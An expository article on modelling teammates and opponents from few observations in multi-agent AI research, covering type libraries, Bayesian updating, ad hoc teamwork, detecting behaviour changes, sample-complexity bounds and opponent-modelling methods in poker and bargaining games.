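# Modelling teammates and opponents from few observations, and noticing when they change

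## What agent models are and how other agents can change

Agent modelling is the part of artificial intelligence research that deals with predicting other decision-makers. An agent is anything that observes its surroundings and acts on them, such as a robot, a program or a person. A self-driving car has to guess whether the van ahead will pull out. A rescue robot does better if it can tell which part of a collapsed building another manufacturer's robot is about to search. The idea goes back to early game theory. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2017) lists fictitious play among the first examples. In fictitious play, each player counts how often the other has made each move and assumes those frequencies are the other's strategy.

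Counting works well enough when the other player sticks to one strategy and the game is long, but often neither is true. The car meets the van once, and the other rescue robot may finish with one building and start on the next. Much later research has therefore gone into models that start from prior knowledge, need only a few observations of the current agent, and adapt when its behaviour changes. For any such model, it matters how many observations it needs and how closely the new agent has to resemble the agents used to build it.

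### The pursuit task

For example, *Ad Hoc Teamwork with Behavior Switching Agents* (Ravula, Alkoby and Stone, 2019) uses a game in which two predators share a square grid with several prey that never move. At each step a predator moves up, down, left or right, or stays put. A predator next to a prey can also capture it, which locks the predator in place for the rest of the game. The pair wins only if both predators capture the same prey before time runs out, so they lose if they capture different prey.

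One of the two is the ego agent, the agent whose behaviour the designer controls. Its partner has already picked a prey but does not announce which. The ego agent has to work out the choice from its partner's moves and go after the same prey.

### Types, beliefs and best responses

Albrecht and Stone define a model of another agent broadly, as a function that takes in some part of the interaction so far and returns a prediction, such as a goal or a label like "aggressive". Here it is more useful to define an agent model narrowly, as a function that predicts another agent's next action from the situation and the history so far.

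A type is one complete way of behaving that another agent may follow, written as a rule that turns any history into probabilities for the next action. In the pursuit task, the partner's type is the prey it is after. Ravula and colleagues wrote out each type in full. A route-planning algorithm finds a path to the prey, the first step on that path gets a score of 0.9, and the other legal moves share the remaining 0.1. A formula called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that are much more even. With five legal moves, the step on the path has a probability of about 0.59 and each of the other four has about 0.1025. The partner therefore strays from its path roughly two steps in five, so a single move is only weak evidence of which prey it is after.

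The ego agent's type library is the finite list of types it considers possible. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2015) describes such a list as a small set of points in an infinite space of possible behaviours. An expert can write the types by hand, a program can generate them from the task description, or a learning algorithm can extract them from old records. With three prey on the grid, the pursuit library has three types. These cover every possible partner only because the designers decided that the partner always chases one of the prey.

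The ego agent's belief is the set of probabilities it assigns to the types, given what it has seen. Before the first move it holds a prior belief, often the same probability for every type. After each observed action it applies Bayes' rule:

Pr(θ | H, a) = π(a | H, θ) · Pr(θ | H) / Σ π(a | H, θ′) · Pr(θ′ | H)

Here θ is a type, H is the history up to now and a is the action just observed. The term π(a | H, θ) is the probability that an agent of type θ would take that action given H. The sum runs over every type θ′ in the library, which makes the new probabilities add up to one.

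Suppose prey A lies due east of the partner, B due north and C due west, and the ego agent starts with a probability of one third for each type. The partner steps east. That step has probability 0.59 under type A and 0.1025 under each of B and C, so the probability of A rises to 0.59 / (0.59 + 0.1025 + 0.1025), or about 0.74. A second step east raises it to 0.94 and a third to 0.99. But if A and B both lie to the east, the first step leaves them at 0.46 each and C at 0.08, and further steps east will not distinguish A from B until the routes to them diverge. The number of observations an ego agent needs therefore depends heavily on how soon the types in its library behave differently.

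Bayes' rule compares the types only with one another. If the partner is wandering and chasing nothing, the three probabilities still add up to one, and a chance run of steps can put nearly all of the probability on one prey. Albrecht and Stone note that, in general, a model can be assigned all the probability and still be almost arbitrarily wrong.

What the ego agent wants in the end is a best response, the strategy that earns most against a given strategy of the others. If it knew the partner was after A, the best response would be to go to A. With only a belief to work from, it can average over the types. Albrecht and colleagues score each of the ego agent's own actions x like this:

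E(x) = Σ Pr(θ | H) · Σ π(a | H, θ) · Q(x, a)

The outer sum runs over types and the inner one over the other agent's possible actions a. Q(x, a) is the immediate payoff plus the best payoff the ego agent can expect afterwards, with its beliefs updated along every possible future. The computation required for the full calculation grows exponentially with the number of players, actions and states, so it becomes very large outside small problems. Ravula and colleagues avoided this calculation by having their ego agent walk towards whichever prey it infers to be the partner's target.

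### Teammates and opponents

Both predators want the same outcome, so the pursuit task is a case of ad hoc teamwork, which means cooperating with teammates one has neither trained with nor made any prior agreement with. In 2010 Stone, Kaminka and colleagues, in *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*, challenged the field to create a single agent able to "efficiently and robustly collaborate with previously unknown teammates" on tasks to which each member can contribute. One of their examples was a pick-up soccer game, where a decent player joins strangers, sees within minutes who is good at what, and fills the missing position.

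They also proposed a way to compare two candidate agents. An evaluator draws a random task and, from a pool of possible teammates, a team that can reach some minimum expected score on it. The team plays the task twice, with the first candidate and then the second replacing the same member. The evaluator repeats this with new draws and adds up the scores, and the candidate with the higher total is the better ad hoc teammate. Both candidates may know the pool, but neither knows which of its members are on the team. Since the test scores only the team's results, an accurate model of the teammates raises a candidate's score only where it leads to better play.

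In *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research*, Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues (2022) set out the assumptions of ad hoc teamwork. The agents have had no chance to coordinate beforehand, the ego agent cannot alter its teammates' policies (their rules for choosing actions), and everyone has a common objective. Teammates may also have private aims that do not conflict with the common one. According to *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (2026), the vast majority of the research is narrower, giving all agents one shared reward, and the teammates are mostly simple hand-written rules or trained policies frozen before the test. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) extends the problem to language models, which have to cooperate through free-form text without an agreed protocol.

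Opponent modelling deals with agents whose interests are partly or fully opposed to the ego agent's. The term comes from games such as chess, and Albrecht and Stone note that many researchers still use it for modelling any other agent, friendly or not. The standard method for chess, minimax, plans against the worst the opponent could do, so it needs no model of that particular opponent. A model is useful when the opponent has weaknesses to exploit. However, an ego agent that relies fully on a wrong model can expose weaknesses of its own, and the opponent has every reason to encourage the mistake. Several methods therefore include a setting between 0 and 1 that controls how much the ego agent relies on its model rather than on the cautious strategy.

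A pursuit partner has no reason to mislead anyone, but the ego agent has no cautious strategy to fall back on, because a predator on its own captures nothing. Its model of the partner has to identify the right prey early, though it doesn't need to predict the exact route. A model of an opponent usually has to be accurate about how often the opponent errs, because that determines whether exploiting the error is worth the risk of being exploited in return.

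### Four kinds of change

The discussion so far assumes that the partner keeps its type. Other agents can violate this assumption in several ways, and a method that handles one may fail on another.

In the mildest case, an agent appears to change but is following one fixed strategy that reacts to history. Tit-for-tat, the rule of copying the other player's last move, produces cooperation in one stretch of a game and retaliation in the next. Albrecht and colleagues give a starker example, a player that cooperates as long as the ego agent does, and after a defection has a fixed probability of defecting for good. Anyone watching only that player's moves would see a sharp break, though the rule stays the same. In the pursuit task, a partner that always heads for the prey nearest the ego agent may turn round when the ego agent crosses the grid. A modeller whose library contains only "chases A",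 "chases B" and "chases C" would infer a switch, while one whose library also contains "follows the ego agent" could explain the turn without one. Whether an agent has changed thus depends partly on how rich the types are. In experiments with human players, Albrecht and Ramamoorthy allowed for people moving between several simple types, although they could have written one complicated type that contained them all.

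When a partner suddenly switches type, it gives up on A and goes for B. Bayes' rule handles this badly because it carries all the old evidence forward. In the example above, each step that fits A and not B multiplies the odds of A over B by about 5.8. After five such steps the odds exceed six thousand to one, and the partner must then take five equally clear steps towards B to bring them back to even. A partner of type A standing next to prey A captures it with certainty, so if the partner walks past, the probability of type A falls to exactly zero. No later observation can raise it, even if the partner comes back for A. Albrecht and colleagues describe a player that draws one of two types afresh each round, each of which always chooses its own distinct action. Once the ego agent has seen both actions, both types have probability zero and the formula divides zero by zero. To handle sudden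 switches, Ravula and colleagues trained a detector for the moment of the switch, so that the ego agent could discard the evidence from before it.

The timing of a switch also matters. *An Axiomatic Framework for Reinforcement Learning in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes models in which a teammate's policy can change within an episode (one run of the task from start to finish) from models in which it can change only between episodes. Switches between episodes are much easier to handle because the ego agent knows when each episode begins and can start it with a fresh belief, whereas nothing marks a switch within an episode.

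When another agent changes gradually, usually because it is learning, there is no single moment of change to detect. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) separates agents that adapt slowly, within bounds, from agents that change abruptly, and describes the basic difficulty as a moving learning target. If the partner is also learning about the ego agent, the ego agent's own play helps move the target. Treating the partner as part of the environment instead of modelling it does not help. *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a shift in the others' policies changes how the world responds to an agent's actions, even when the environment itself stays the same.

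Drift is easier to handle if the ego agent knows the learning rule. Stone and Kraus studied a teammate that repeatedly chooses between levers with unknown payoffs and always pulls the one with the best average so far. Its choices shift as the averages do, but the rule is fixed and known, so a better-informed partner can calculate which lever to pull to teach the learner something useful. An unknown learning rule is harder to handle. Mirsky and colleagues judged in 2022 that existing ad hoc methods were not designed for teammates that adapt, except for the method of Albrecht and colleagues, in which a teammate's type can be a learning rule.

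Finally, a team's membership can change even when no individual agent does. *A General Learning Framework for Open Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Rahman, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) studies teams whose members enter and leave without notice. If a third predator enters the grid, the ego agent has no history for it and has to start from the prior. The ego agent's observations also get longer, which is a problem for the many neural networks that accept only fixed-size inputs. A detector for type switches addresses neither problem.

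### Two stores of data

When a method is said to need "few samples", the samples are observations of the present partner. The method may also rely on a very large set of pre-training data, gathered earlier from other partners. For example, Ravula and colleagues trained their detector on 10,000 simulated examples, and in play it uses a window of the partner's last ten to twenty moves.

*RecBayes* (2025) divides the work in the same way. It trains a classifier on records of earlier interactions, then uses it during play to estimate which known team and task the ego agent faces. Barrett, Stone and colleagues (2013), in *Teamwork with Limited Knowledge of Teammates*, used both past interactions and current observations to build the teammate models themselves. They learned models of past teammates and tested the resulting agent with more than 40 unknown teams that other people had designed without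 ad hoc teamwork in mind. They also added a procedure that improves the models when a limited number of observations of the current teammates is available.

Pre-training data helps only to the extent that the new partner resembles the old ones. Barrett, Rosenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that their later system, PLASTIC, assumes some similarity between past and current teammates. They did not ensure that their test teams met this assumption, which makes their tests more informative than tests with hand-picked partners.

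When a partner changes its behaviour, the pre-training data remains as useful as before, provided the system has already seen that kind of behaviour. But only observations made since the change describe what the current partner is doing, so an ego agent forty moves into a game may have just three useful observations of its partner.

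## How much data a model learned from scratch needs

If the ego agent already knows which three prey its partner might be after, three moves can be enough to tell which one it is. Without a list of types, it has to estimate from its observations alone how often the other agent takes each action in each situation. Elementary statistics gives a fair idea of how many observations it needs.

### Counting observations

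Take one decision with two options, such as an opponent that can either call a bet or fold. Suppose it calls with a fixed probability p, and the ego agent estimates p by the fraction of calls in the n such decisions it has seen. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, limits the chance that the estimate is off by e or more:

Pr(|estimate − p| ≥ e) ≤ 2 · exp(−2ne²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to d, the acceptable risk of a larger error, and solving for n gives:

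n = ln(2/d) / (2e²)

For an error of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence, e is 0.1 and d is 0.05, so n is 3.69/0.02, or about 185 observations. Raising the confidence to 99% increases this only to 265, but at 95% confidence, an error of at most 0.05 takes 738 observations, and an error of at most 0.01 takes more than 18,000. The inequality holds for every possible p, so it can overestimate the number needed. The standard normal approximation gives about 96 observations for the first case when p is near one half, but this number also quadruples when the allowed error is halved.

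A whole game contains many such decisions. Leduc poker, a small game that researchers often use for tests, has a deck of six cards (two jacks, two queens and two kings). Each player holds one private card, and the dealer turns over one public card between two rounds of betting. An information set is a group of situations that the player making the decision cannot tell apart. In Leduc, it consists of the player's own card, the public card if it is out, and the betting so far. *Scalable Opponent Strategy Estimation in Imperfect-Information Games* (Nguyen, Seo and Wang, 2026) counts 468 information sets for each player. At 185 observations each, a complete model needs about 86,600 observed decisions, assuming that all the information sets come up equally often. One player makes at most four decisions in a hand, so observing that many takes at least 21,000 hands.

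Even then, the 95% confidence applies to each estimate separately, so about 23 of the 468 could be off by more than 0.1. To be 95% confident that all 468 are within 0.1, the ego agent needs 492 observations per information set, or about 230,000 in total.

An ego agent needs fewer observations if it makes assumptions about its opponent. Suits never affect who wins in Leduc, so the agent may assume that its opponent ignores them and merge the information sets that differ only in suit. This leaves 144 information sets and reduces the observations needed from 86,600 to about 26,600. If the opponent does pay attention to suits, the model will be wrong however many hands the agent plays.

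### What the ego agent does not get to see

Real play does not reach all 468 information sets equally often. Only 18 of them belong to the first betting round, and every hand passes through one or two of those. The decisions of the second round, which many hands never reach, are spread over the other 450. If one of these comes up once in a thousand hands, observing it 185 times takes about 185,000 hands.

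Nguyen and colleagues measured how much of an opponent's strategy appears at all in the observed plays, where a play is one complete hand or negotiation. They averaged the results over Leduc and two versions of a bargaining game. After as many plays as the opponent had information sets, the ego agent's observations were compatible with only about a fifth of the opponent's possible sequences of decisions. After a hundred times as many plays, a sixth to a fifth of the sequences were still not compatible with any observation. The ego agent chose its moves at random, which spreads the observations widely, so an agent that plays to win will usually see less.

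Rare situations also matter less to the payoff, except those that the ego agent could bring about often if it knew how profitable that would be.

Hidden information is a separate problem. *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried, 2025) uses Kuhn poker as its test game. Kuhn poker has three cards (king, queen and jack) and allows a single bet of one dollar. When a player folds, neither player sees the other's card. Suppose the ego agent bets with the king in a hundred hands, and the opponent calls with 40% of its queens and none of its jacks. The opponent holds a queen in about 50 of those hands and a jack in the other 50, so the ego agent sees about 20 calls with a queen and 80 folds with an unknown card. If it tallied only the cards it saw, it would conclude that the opponent always calls with a queen.

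The ego agent can correct for this because it knows how the dealer shuffles. The opponent must have held a queen in half the hands, so 20 calls in a hundred hands mean it calls with a queen 40% of the time. But the correction doubles any error in the observed frequency. By Hoeffding's inequality, the agent now needs 738 bets with a king to estimate the calling rate within 0.1, compared with about 370 if the opponent always showed its card.

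The ego agent never observes some of the other player's decisions because its own play never leads to them. The second player in Kuhn poker has six information sets, one for each card after a bet and one for each card after a check. An ego agent that moves first and always bets will learn nothing about the three that follow a check, however many hands it plays. It may always bet because a mistaken early model makes betting look best. Ganzfried notes that best responses to the current model do not guarantee the necessary observations, so the ego agent may have to deliberately try other actions to get them.

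Some gaps in a model don't matter. Nguyen and colleagues call two opponent strategies observationally equivalent if the ego agent's observations have the same probabilities under both, whatever the ego agent does. In their bargaining game, Deal or No Deal, two players divide items that they value differently, and neither ever learns the other's values. One opponent might accept a certain final offer only when it values hats most, and another only when it values balls most. If each opponent is equally likely to value any of three kinds of item most, and this preference has not influenced the earlier moves, both accept a third of the time. The ego agent can't tell them apart by playing, but it doesn't need to. Its observations include its own payoff, so any strategy it chooses earns the same on average against both, and they have the same best responses.

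### Opponents with memory

In a repeated game, the other agent's action can also depend on earlier rounds, as in tit-for-tat. If each player has two moves, a round has four possible outcomes, and an opponent that reacts to the last k rounds can behave differently in each of 4^k situations. A memory of five rounds gives 1,024 situations, and observing each one 185 times takes almost 190,000 rounds.

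An opponent that never randomises is easier to model in one respect, because a single observation shows what it does in a given situation. The simplest of these opponents repeats a fixed sequence of moves regardless of what the ego agent does. *Investigating Advanced Reasoning of Large Language Models via Black-Box Environment Interaction* (Yin, Wu et al., 2026) estimates how many observations various hidden rules require. For a sequence of period P, its estimate is P + 1, which covers one full cycle and one more move to confirm it. This is correct only if the ego agent already knows P. An opponent that always plays rock has a period of 1, so the estimate is two observations, but after two rounds it looks the same as an opponent that repeats six rocks followed by one paper.

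If the ego agent knows only that the period is at most N, then 2N observations are enough. This follows from a result in *Lower Bounds for Active Automata Learning*, by Kruger, Garhewal and Vaandrager, on machines with a single possible input. If the ego agent knows no limit on the period, it can never be certain, because the next move might break the pattern.

An opponent that reacts to the ego agent is much harder to model. Theorists often treat such an opponent as a finite automaton, a machine with a limited number of internal states that moves between them after each input. Tit-for-tat has two states, one for each move it might be about to copy. Yin and colleagues say that learning an opponent with S states and |A| possible actions requires O(S|A|) membership queries, a number that grows no faster than S times |A|. In a membership query, the ego agent feeds in a sequence of moves from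 the start and sees how the machine responds.

Dana Angluin's work on learning automata contradicts that figure. An opponent might defect in every round unless the ego agent's first 20 moves match a secret sequence, in which case it cooperates from round 21 on. This opponent has 22 states, 21 for progress through the sequence and one for failure, so with two actions, S|A| is 44. But there are 2²⁰ possible sequences, and each failed attempt rules out only one.

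Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, proved that no method can do better than this in the worst case. In the proof, an adversary who has not chosen a secret keeps a list of all strings of n bits, answers "no" to each attempt and crosses the attempted string off. Every answer is consistent with every string still on the list, so the learner cannot be sure until one string is left, which takes 2ⁿ − 1 queries, or 1,048,575 for 20 moves. S|A| is only the number of entries in the automaton's transition table. That many trials would be enough if the ego agent could put its opponent into any state and recognise which state the opponent was in, but it can do neither.

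Angluin's efficient method for learning automata needs a second kind of question, the equivalence query. The learner proposes a complete model, and a teacher who knows the true one either confirms it or gives a counterexample, a sequence on which the model fails. If the learner proposes "always defects" for the opponent above, any counterexample must contain the secret. According to Kruger and colleagues, the best algorithms need on the order of kn² + n log m queries, at most n − 1 of them equivalence queries, where k is the number of inputs, n the number of states and m the length of the longest counterexample. For the 22-state opponent, this is on the order of a thousand queries. They also prove that a weighted total of both kinds of query has a lower bound that grows with the square of the number of states. O(S|A|) is therefore too low in general, even with a helpful teacher.

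Opponents do not supply counterexamples on request, and a learner gains little from being told only that its guess is wrong. *Formalized Run-Time Analysis of Active Learning* (2026) contains a computer-checked proof that, with a teacher who gives no counterexamples, no learner can identify every automaton in a number of queries polynomial in its size. The proof again relies on a secret word. If the learner does not know how many states the automaton might have, membership queries alone cannot identify it in finite time, a result that *Canonical Algebraic Generators in Automata Learning* (2023) attributes to Moore. For example, an opponent that has defected for a million rounds might still respond differently to a longer sequence of moves.

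These worst cases concern exact identification. Angluin showed that the number of random examples needed for an approximate answer to the secret-string problem grows only linearly with the string's length. This is because a model that predicts "always defects" is almost never wrong when the ego agent's moves are random. Such a model is good enough if the ego agent only has to predict its opponent, but if cooperation would bring large gains, an agent that ignores the secret may miss most of its possible payoff.

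The query counts also assume that the learner can start over for each query, which it often can't do in a single long game. If the secret must come in the first 20 moves, one wrong move ends the search. A single defection also ends it against any opponent that then retaliates forever.

### Why some models never converge

More data does not always correct a model's errors, even when the opponent is fixed and has no memory. Ganzfried calls a method consistent if its model approaches the opponent's true strategy as the number of plays grows, and proves that Bayesian best response, an established method, is not consistent. The practical version draws a small number of complete strategies before the match and reweights them by Bayes' rule during play, and the ego agent responds to their weighted average.

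Ganzfried gives two counterexamples in rock-paper-scissors. In the first, the opponent plays rock with probability 0.8 and the other two moves with probability 0.1 each. The three sampled strategies play rock with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A weighted average of these can't exceed 0.5, so the model's estimate for rock never gets near 0.8.

In the second case, the opponent plays each move a third of the time, and the samples, as probabilities of rock, paper and scissors, are (0.2, 0.4, 0.4), (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.3, 0.5). Their plain average equals the opponent's strategy. However, Bayes' rule weights each sample by the probability that it alone would have produced the whole record. After a long run with equal numbers of each move, that probability depends on the product of the sample's three numbers, which is 0.032 for the first sample, 0.018 for the second and 0.030 for the third.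 The first sample's small advantage compounds over the rounds. After 300 rounds, that sample holds about 99.8% of the weight, so the model predicts rock only about a fifth of the time.

Neither mistake would lower the ego agent's expected payoff in rock-paper-scissors. In the first example, paper is the best response to both the predicted and the actual strategy. In the second, every response has the same expected payoff because the opponent plays uniformly at random. An inconsistent method can still achieve a high payoff, so its failures should be measured by payoff as well as accuracy.

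In rock-paper-scissors, one could repair the method by including the three pure strategies among the samples, since every strategy is a mixture of those. But in games with many successive decisions, the number of pure strategies grows exponentially with the size of the game tree. Ganzfried instead drops the samples and estimates the strategy directly, in a form that makes the calculation manageable.

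The form is known as the sequence form. It describes the opponent by a weight y for each sequence of its own actions, equal to the product of the probabilities with which it chooses them. If it raises with probability 0.5 and later, at a particular information set, calls with probability 0.4, then the sequence "raise, call" has weight 0.2. At each information set, the weights of the possible continuations must add up to the weight of the sequence that led there. These conditions are linear equations, written Fy = f. The method then looks for the weights that maximise

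Σ (α_r − 1) · log y_r + Σ_t log( Σ q_r · y_r )

subject to those equations and to y ≥ 0. The first sum runs over all the opponent's sequences r and contains the prior, with every α_r at least 1. The second runs over the plays t. Inside its logarithm, the sum covers only the sequences compatible with what the ego agent saw in that play, each with a factor q_r for the relative probability of the cards. When the opponent folds to a bet from the king, for example, the term is log(½ · y for folding a queen + ½ · y for folding a jack). The method therefore uses the hidden card without having to guess it.

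Each logarithm contains a linear expression, so the objective is concave and a search can't get stuck at a local maximum lower than the global one. Ganzfried maximizes it by gradient ascent, moving after each step to the nearest set of weights that satisfies the equations. The expressions would not be linear if the variables were the separate action probabilities, because those are multiplied together along each sequence.

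The resulting method, FMAP (full maximum a posteriori), converges to the opponent's true strategy if the ego agent keeps collecting observations that, taken together, fit only one strategy. Visiting every information set is not enough. In the hats and balls example, the ego agent can reach the final offer any number of times without learning which preference leads to acceptance.

In Ganzfried's experiment, the ego agent played 3,000 hands of Kuhn poker against each of 100 opponents, drawn from the same prior that the methods assumed. A best response to the true strategy would have earned 0.576 dollars per hand. By the last hand, FMAP had an expected payoff of 0.573, against 0.557 for Bayesian best response with ten samples. The best Nash equilibrium strategy, which is safe against any opponent but does not adapt, earned 0.173. FMAP moved ahead of the sampling methods within the first hundred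 hands, so it was playing well long before it could have collected the 1,110 observations that an accurate model would need (185 at each of six information sets). Consistency added less than two cents a hand in this game, compared with nearly forty for having any model at all.

### Combining known strategies, or doing without them

Nguyen and colleagues tested both approaches in larger games and against opponents chosen to suit one approach or the other. Besides Leduc, they used a small and a large version of Deal or No Deal with up to three alternating proposals. Depending on who moves first, the players have 195 and 1,560 information sets in the small version, and 2,190 and 59,130 in the large one.

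Their first method, Strategy Library Mixture Estimation (SLME), starts from a type library of 48 strategies in Leduc and 60 in each version of Deal or No Deal. It assumes that the opponent picks one of these strategies at random before each play, and it estimates each strategy's weight, which is how often the opponent picks it. For every recorded play, SLME divides credit among the strategies according to their current weights and how likely each was to produce that play. Each strategy's average credit becomes its new weight, and the procedure repeats. The objective is again concave, so the weights approach the best possible mixture. In Ganzfried's second example, the method would give each sample a weight of one third.

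The second method, Observation-Induced Strategy Reconstruction (OISR), has no library. It solves a problem like FMAP's but keeps only the information sets that could have occurred in the recorded plays, and assigns equal probabilities to the opponent's actions everywhere else. This makes it much faster than FMAP. In the large bargaining game, some preliminary FMAP runs had not finished after six days.

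Each method faced ten opponents from each of three classes in each seat. Opponents in the first class played a single library strategy, and those in the second drew a strategy at random before each play from a fixed subset of the library. Both classes are representable, meaning that their observable behaviour matches a library type or some mixture of types. The third class was unrepresentable. Its opponents had random action probabilities at every information set, and Nguyen and colleagues verified that no mixture of library strategies would look the same to the ego agent.

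The results are in regret, the payoff lost by responding to the model instead of to the other agent's true strategy. To compare games with different stakes, Nguyen and colleagues divided it by the regret of an ego agent that assumes its opponent picks every legal action with equal probability. On this scale, 0 is perfect play, 1 is no better than the uniform guess, and a higher number is worse than guessing. In the main test, all methods learned from the same records of an ego agent playing at random:

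| Opponent | SLME (library) | Bayesian best response (library) | OISR (no library) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single library strategy | Below 0.07 at 0.1 plays per information set, below 0.01 at 1 | Below 0.07 at 0.01 | First below 0.07 at 10 or 100 |
| Mixture of library strategies | Below 0.07 at 0.1, below 0.01 at 1 | 0.07 to 0.15 | First below 0.07 at 10 or 100 |
| Unrepresentable | About 1 or worse at every size | About 1 or worse at every size | 0.021 to 0.058 at 100 |

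In Leduc, five hands (0.01 plays per information set) were enough for Bayesian best response to play well against a single library strategy, while OISR was still at the level of the uniform guess. SLME needed 47 hands to get below 0.07 and 468 to get below 0.01. The library-free methods did not get that low against representable opponents even with 46,800 hands.

The library saves so much data because it leaves far fewer numbers to estimate. SLME estimates 48 weights, and each hand gives it information about all of them, while a hand gives OISR information about only the few information sets it might have passed through. The weights also do not have to be exact for SLME to play well. Its predictions became many times more accurate between 468 and 46,800 hands, but its play was already nearly perfect after 468.

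The same library was useless at every sample size against opponents it could not represent. OISR did learn them, reaching a regret of 0.058 in Leduc, close to FMAP's 0.040. It used 46,800 hands, about the scale expected from the counting argument for a model learned from scratch. At the same ratio, the large bargaining game would need 5.9 million negotiations when the opponent moves second.

A wrong library hurt results more when the ego agent had to learn while playing. Over 4,680 hands of Leduc, it refitted its model after every hand and played a best response to that model in the next. SLME got below 0.01 within 110 hands against representable opponents. Against unrepresentable ones, OISR averaged 0.49 and FMAP 0.54, while the library methods and an older library-free method averaged between 1.6 and 3.9. An ego agent with a confident but wrong model tries to exploit weaknesses its opponent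 doesn't have, so it would have done better to assume uniform play. Making one decision in ten at random, to gather more varied observations, raised OISR's average from 0.49 to 1.4, so exploration did more harm than good over that many hands.

The unrepresentable opponents were an extreme case because their action probabilities were random at every information set, which left no pattern for a library to capture. People and programs usually have patterns, and many would probably be close to a mixture of known strategies without matching it. Nguyen and colleagues did not include such opponents, so the experiment does not show how quickly a library becomes less useful as opponents differ more from the strategies in it. Some of the individual results are also quite uncertain, since there were only ten opponents per class and seat.

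Every opponent in both studies kept the same strategy throughout, and the convergence proofs depend on that. If a Leduc opponent switched strategies every 500 hands, SLME could still learn each new strategy before the next switch, given a suitable library and a way to tell when to discard old hands. OISR would have data from only about one hand per information set by then.

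## Identifying an agent from a list of known types

An ego agent with a type library only has to find out which of K complete descriptions fits the other agent, and every action it sees is evidence about which one does. Information theory gives an estimate of how many actions it needs to see.

### How much one observation is worth

Suppose another agent repeatedly goes left or right, and the library has two types, one that goes left with probability 0.8 and one that goes left with probability 0.2. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds between the types by the ratio of the observed move's probabilities under the two types. A move to the left therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the 0.8 type by 4, and a move to the right divides them by 4. The log odds rise or fall by ln 4, about 1.39. If the 0.8 type is correct, the log odds in its favour rise by an average of 0.8 × 1.39 − 0.2 × 1.39, or 0.83,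 per move.

This average is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of the true type from its rival, the expected evidence per observation. If the true type takes action a with probability p(a) and the rival with probability q(a), then:

KL = Σ p(a) · ln( p(a) / q(a) )

The sum runs over the possible actions. KL is zero if the two types assign the same probabilities and positive otherwise. Starting from even odds, the logarithm of the odds after n observations is about n times KL, so the ego agent needs roughly

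n ≈ ln(target odds) / KL

Odds of 99 to 1 correspond to log odds of ln 99, or 4.60. Dividing by 0.83 gives 5.5, so the ego agent needs about 6 observations to tell these two types apart. If the types instead go left with probabilities 0.55 and 0.45, each observation adds only 0.020 to the log odds on average, and the ego agent needs about 229.

Individual cases vary around these numbers. To pass 99 to 1 in the easy case, the ego agent has to see at least four more lefts than rights, because a lead of three gives odds of only 64 to 1. After six moves, it has a lead of at least four about two times in three. In the pursuit task, a step is worth about 0.85 when the prey lie in different directions. Reaching 99 to 1 against both of the other prey takes about six steps, so the three straight steps east in the earlier example were lucky.

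The number of moves needed to identify the other agent's type can also depend on which type is the true one. If the other agent goes left half the time and the rival type always goes left, the first move to the right rules out the rival, which takes two moves on average. If the other agent always goes left and the rival type does so half the time, each move only doubles the odds in favour of the true type, and the ego agent needs seven moves.

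With K equally probable types, the true one has to outweigh the other K − 1 combined, so the target becomes ln(99 · (K − 1)). If every wrong type is as far from the true one as 0.2 is from 0.8, ten types take about 8 observations and a thousand take about 14. Lengthening the list therefore adds few observations as long as the types stay distinct. The number needed depends mostly on how close the nearest wrong type is to the true one, and longer lists tend to include closer ones. However, confusing two nearly identical types usually does little harm, because the same response works well against both.

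If one type of Leduc poker player took a particular action with probability 0.8 at every information set, and another type took it with probability 0.2, six observations would be enough to tell them apart, whereas a complete model takes about 86,600. This is how an ego agent with a library of known types could play well after five hands.

### From observed actions to a response

Game theorists have used types since 1967, when John Harsanyi introduced them to describe what each player privately knows. His analysis assumed that all the players know how likely each type is. In 2013, Albrecht and Ramamoorthy dropped that assumption and turned the idea into Harsanyi-Bellman Ad Hoc Coordination (HBA), a procedure for a single agent interacting with others it doesn't know. HBA uses Richard Bellman's equation to plan ahead.

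The designer first supplies a library and a prior. After each observed action, HBA updates its belief by Bayes' rule. Over a whole history, the evidence for a type is its likelihood, the product of the probabilities that it gave to each action:

L(H | θ) = π(a₀ | H₀, θ) · π(a₁ | H₁, θ) · π(a₂ | H₂, θ) · …

If there are several other agents, HBA keeps a separate belief about each one's type and multiplies the probabilities, which assumes that the types are independent. It then takes the action with the highest expected payoff.

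Albrecht and colleagues tested HBA in 78 repeated games with two players and two actions each. Its library held ten computer-generated types, always including the true one. HBA often identified the other player's type after three to five rounds, and in most cases in under 20. Three to five rounds is plausible because many of the generated types never randomised, so a single wrong prediction ruled such a type out.

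The choice of prior still affected payoffs long after HBA had found the true type. Different priors led HBA to make different opening moves, and the other player's reactions to those moves changed the rest of the game. One prior gave more weight to types against which HBA could earn a lot. It consistently raised HBA's payoffs, although its weights did not depend on the other player's true type. Even a uniform prior can therefore influence payoffs when the other agent responds to early moves.

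Multiplying probabilities is right for an agent that keeps one type. For an agent that draws a new type at random each round, Albrecht and colleagues tried adding the probabilities instead, so that no single action could eliminate a type for good. They proved that the sum converges to how often the agent uses each type if the types' average randomness and average overlap both go to zero as the game goes on. Without those conditions, it can fail. Suppose one type always plays A, another plays A half the time, and the agent is the first type. Multiplying drives the second type's probability to zero, but adding keeps it at one third.

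### Building the library from past teammates

HBA doesn't specify where its types come from. *Making Friends on the Fly* (Barrett, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2016) describes PLASTIC, a system that learns them from earlier teammates. In the paper's pursuit game, four predators must surround a randomly moving prey on a grid whose edges wrap around. For each kind of past teammate, PLASTIC trains a decision tree on 50,000 observed steps, and that tree becomes one type. The tree predicts the teammate's next move from features such as the relative positions of the prey and the other predators, and the teammate's last two moves.

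Learned types are never exactly right, and under Bayes' rule one action that a model considered impossible removes it permanently. PLASTIC therefore uses a gentler rule called polynomial weights. After each observed action it multiplies a model's weight by

1 − η · (1 − P(action | model))

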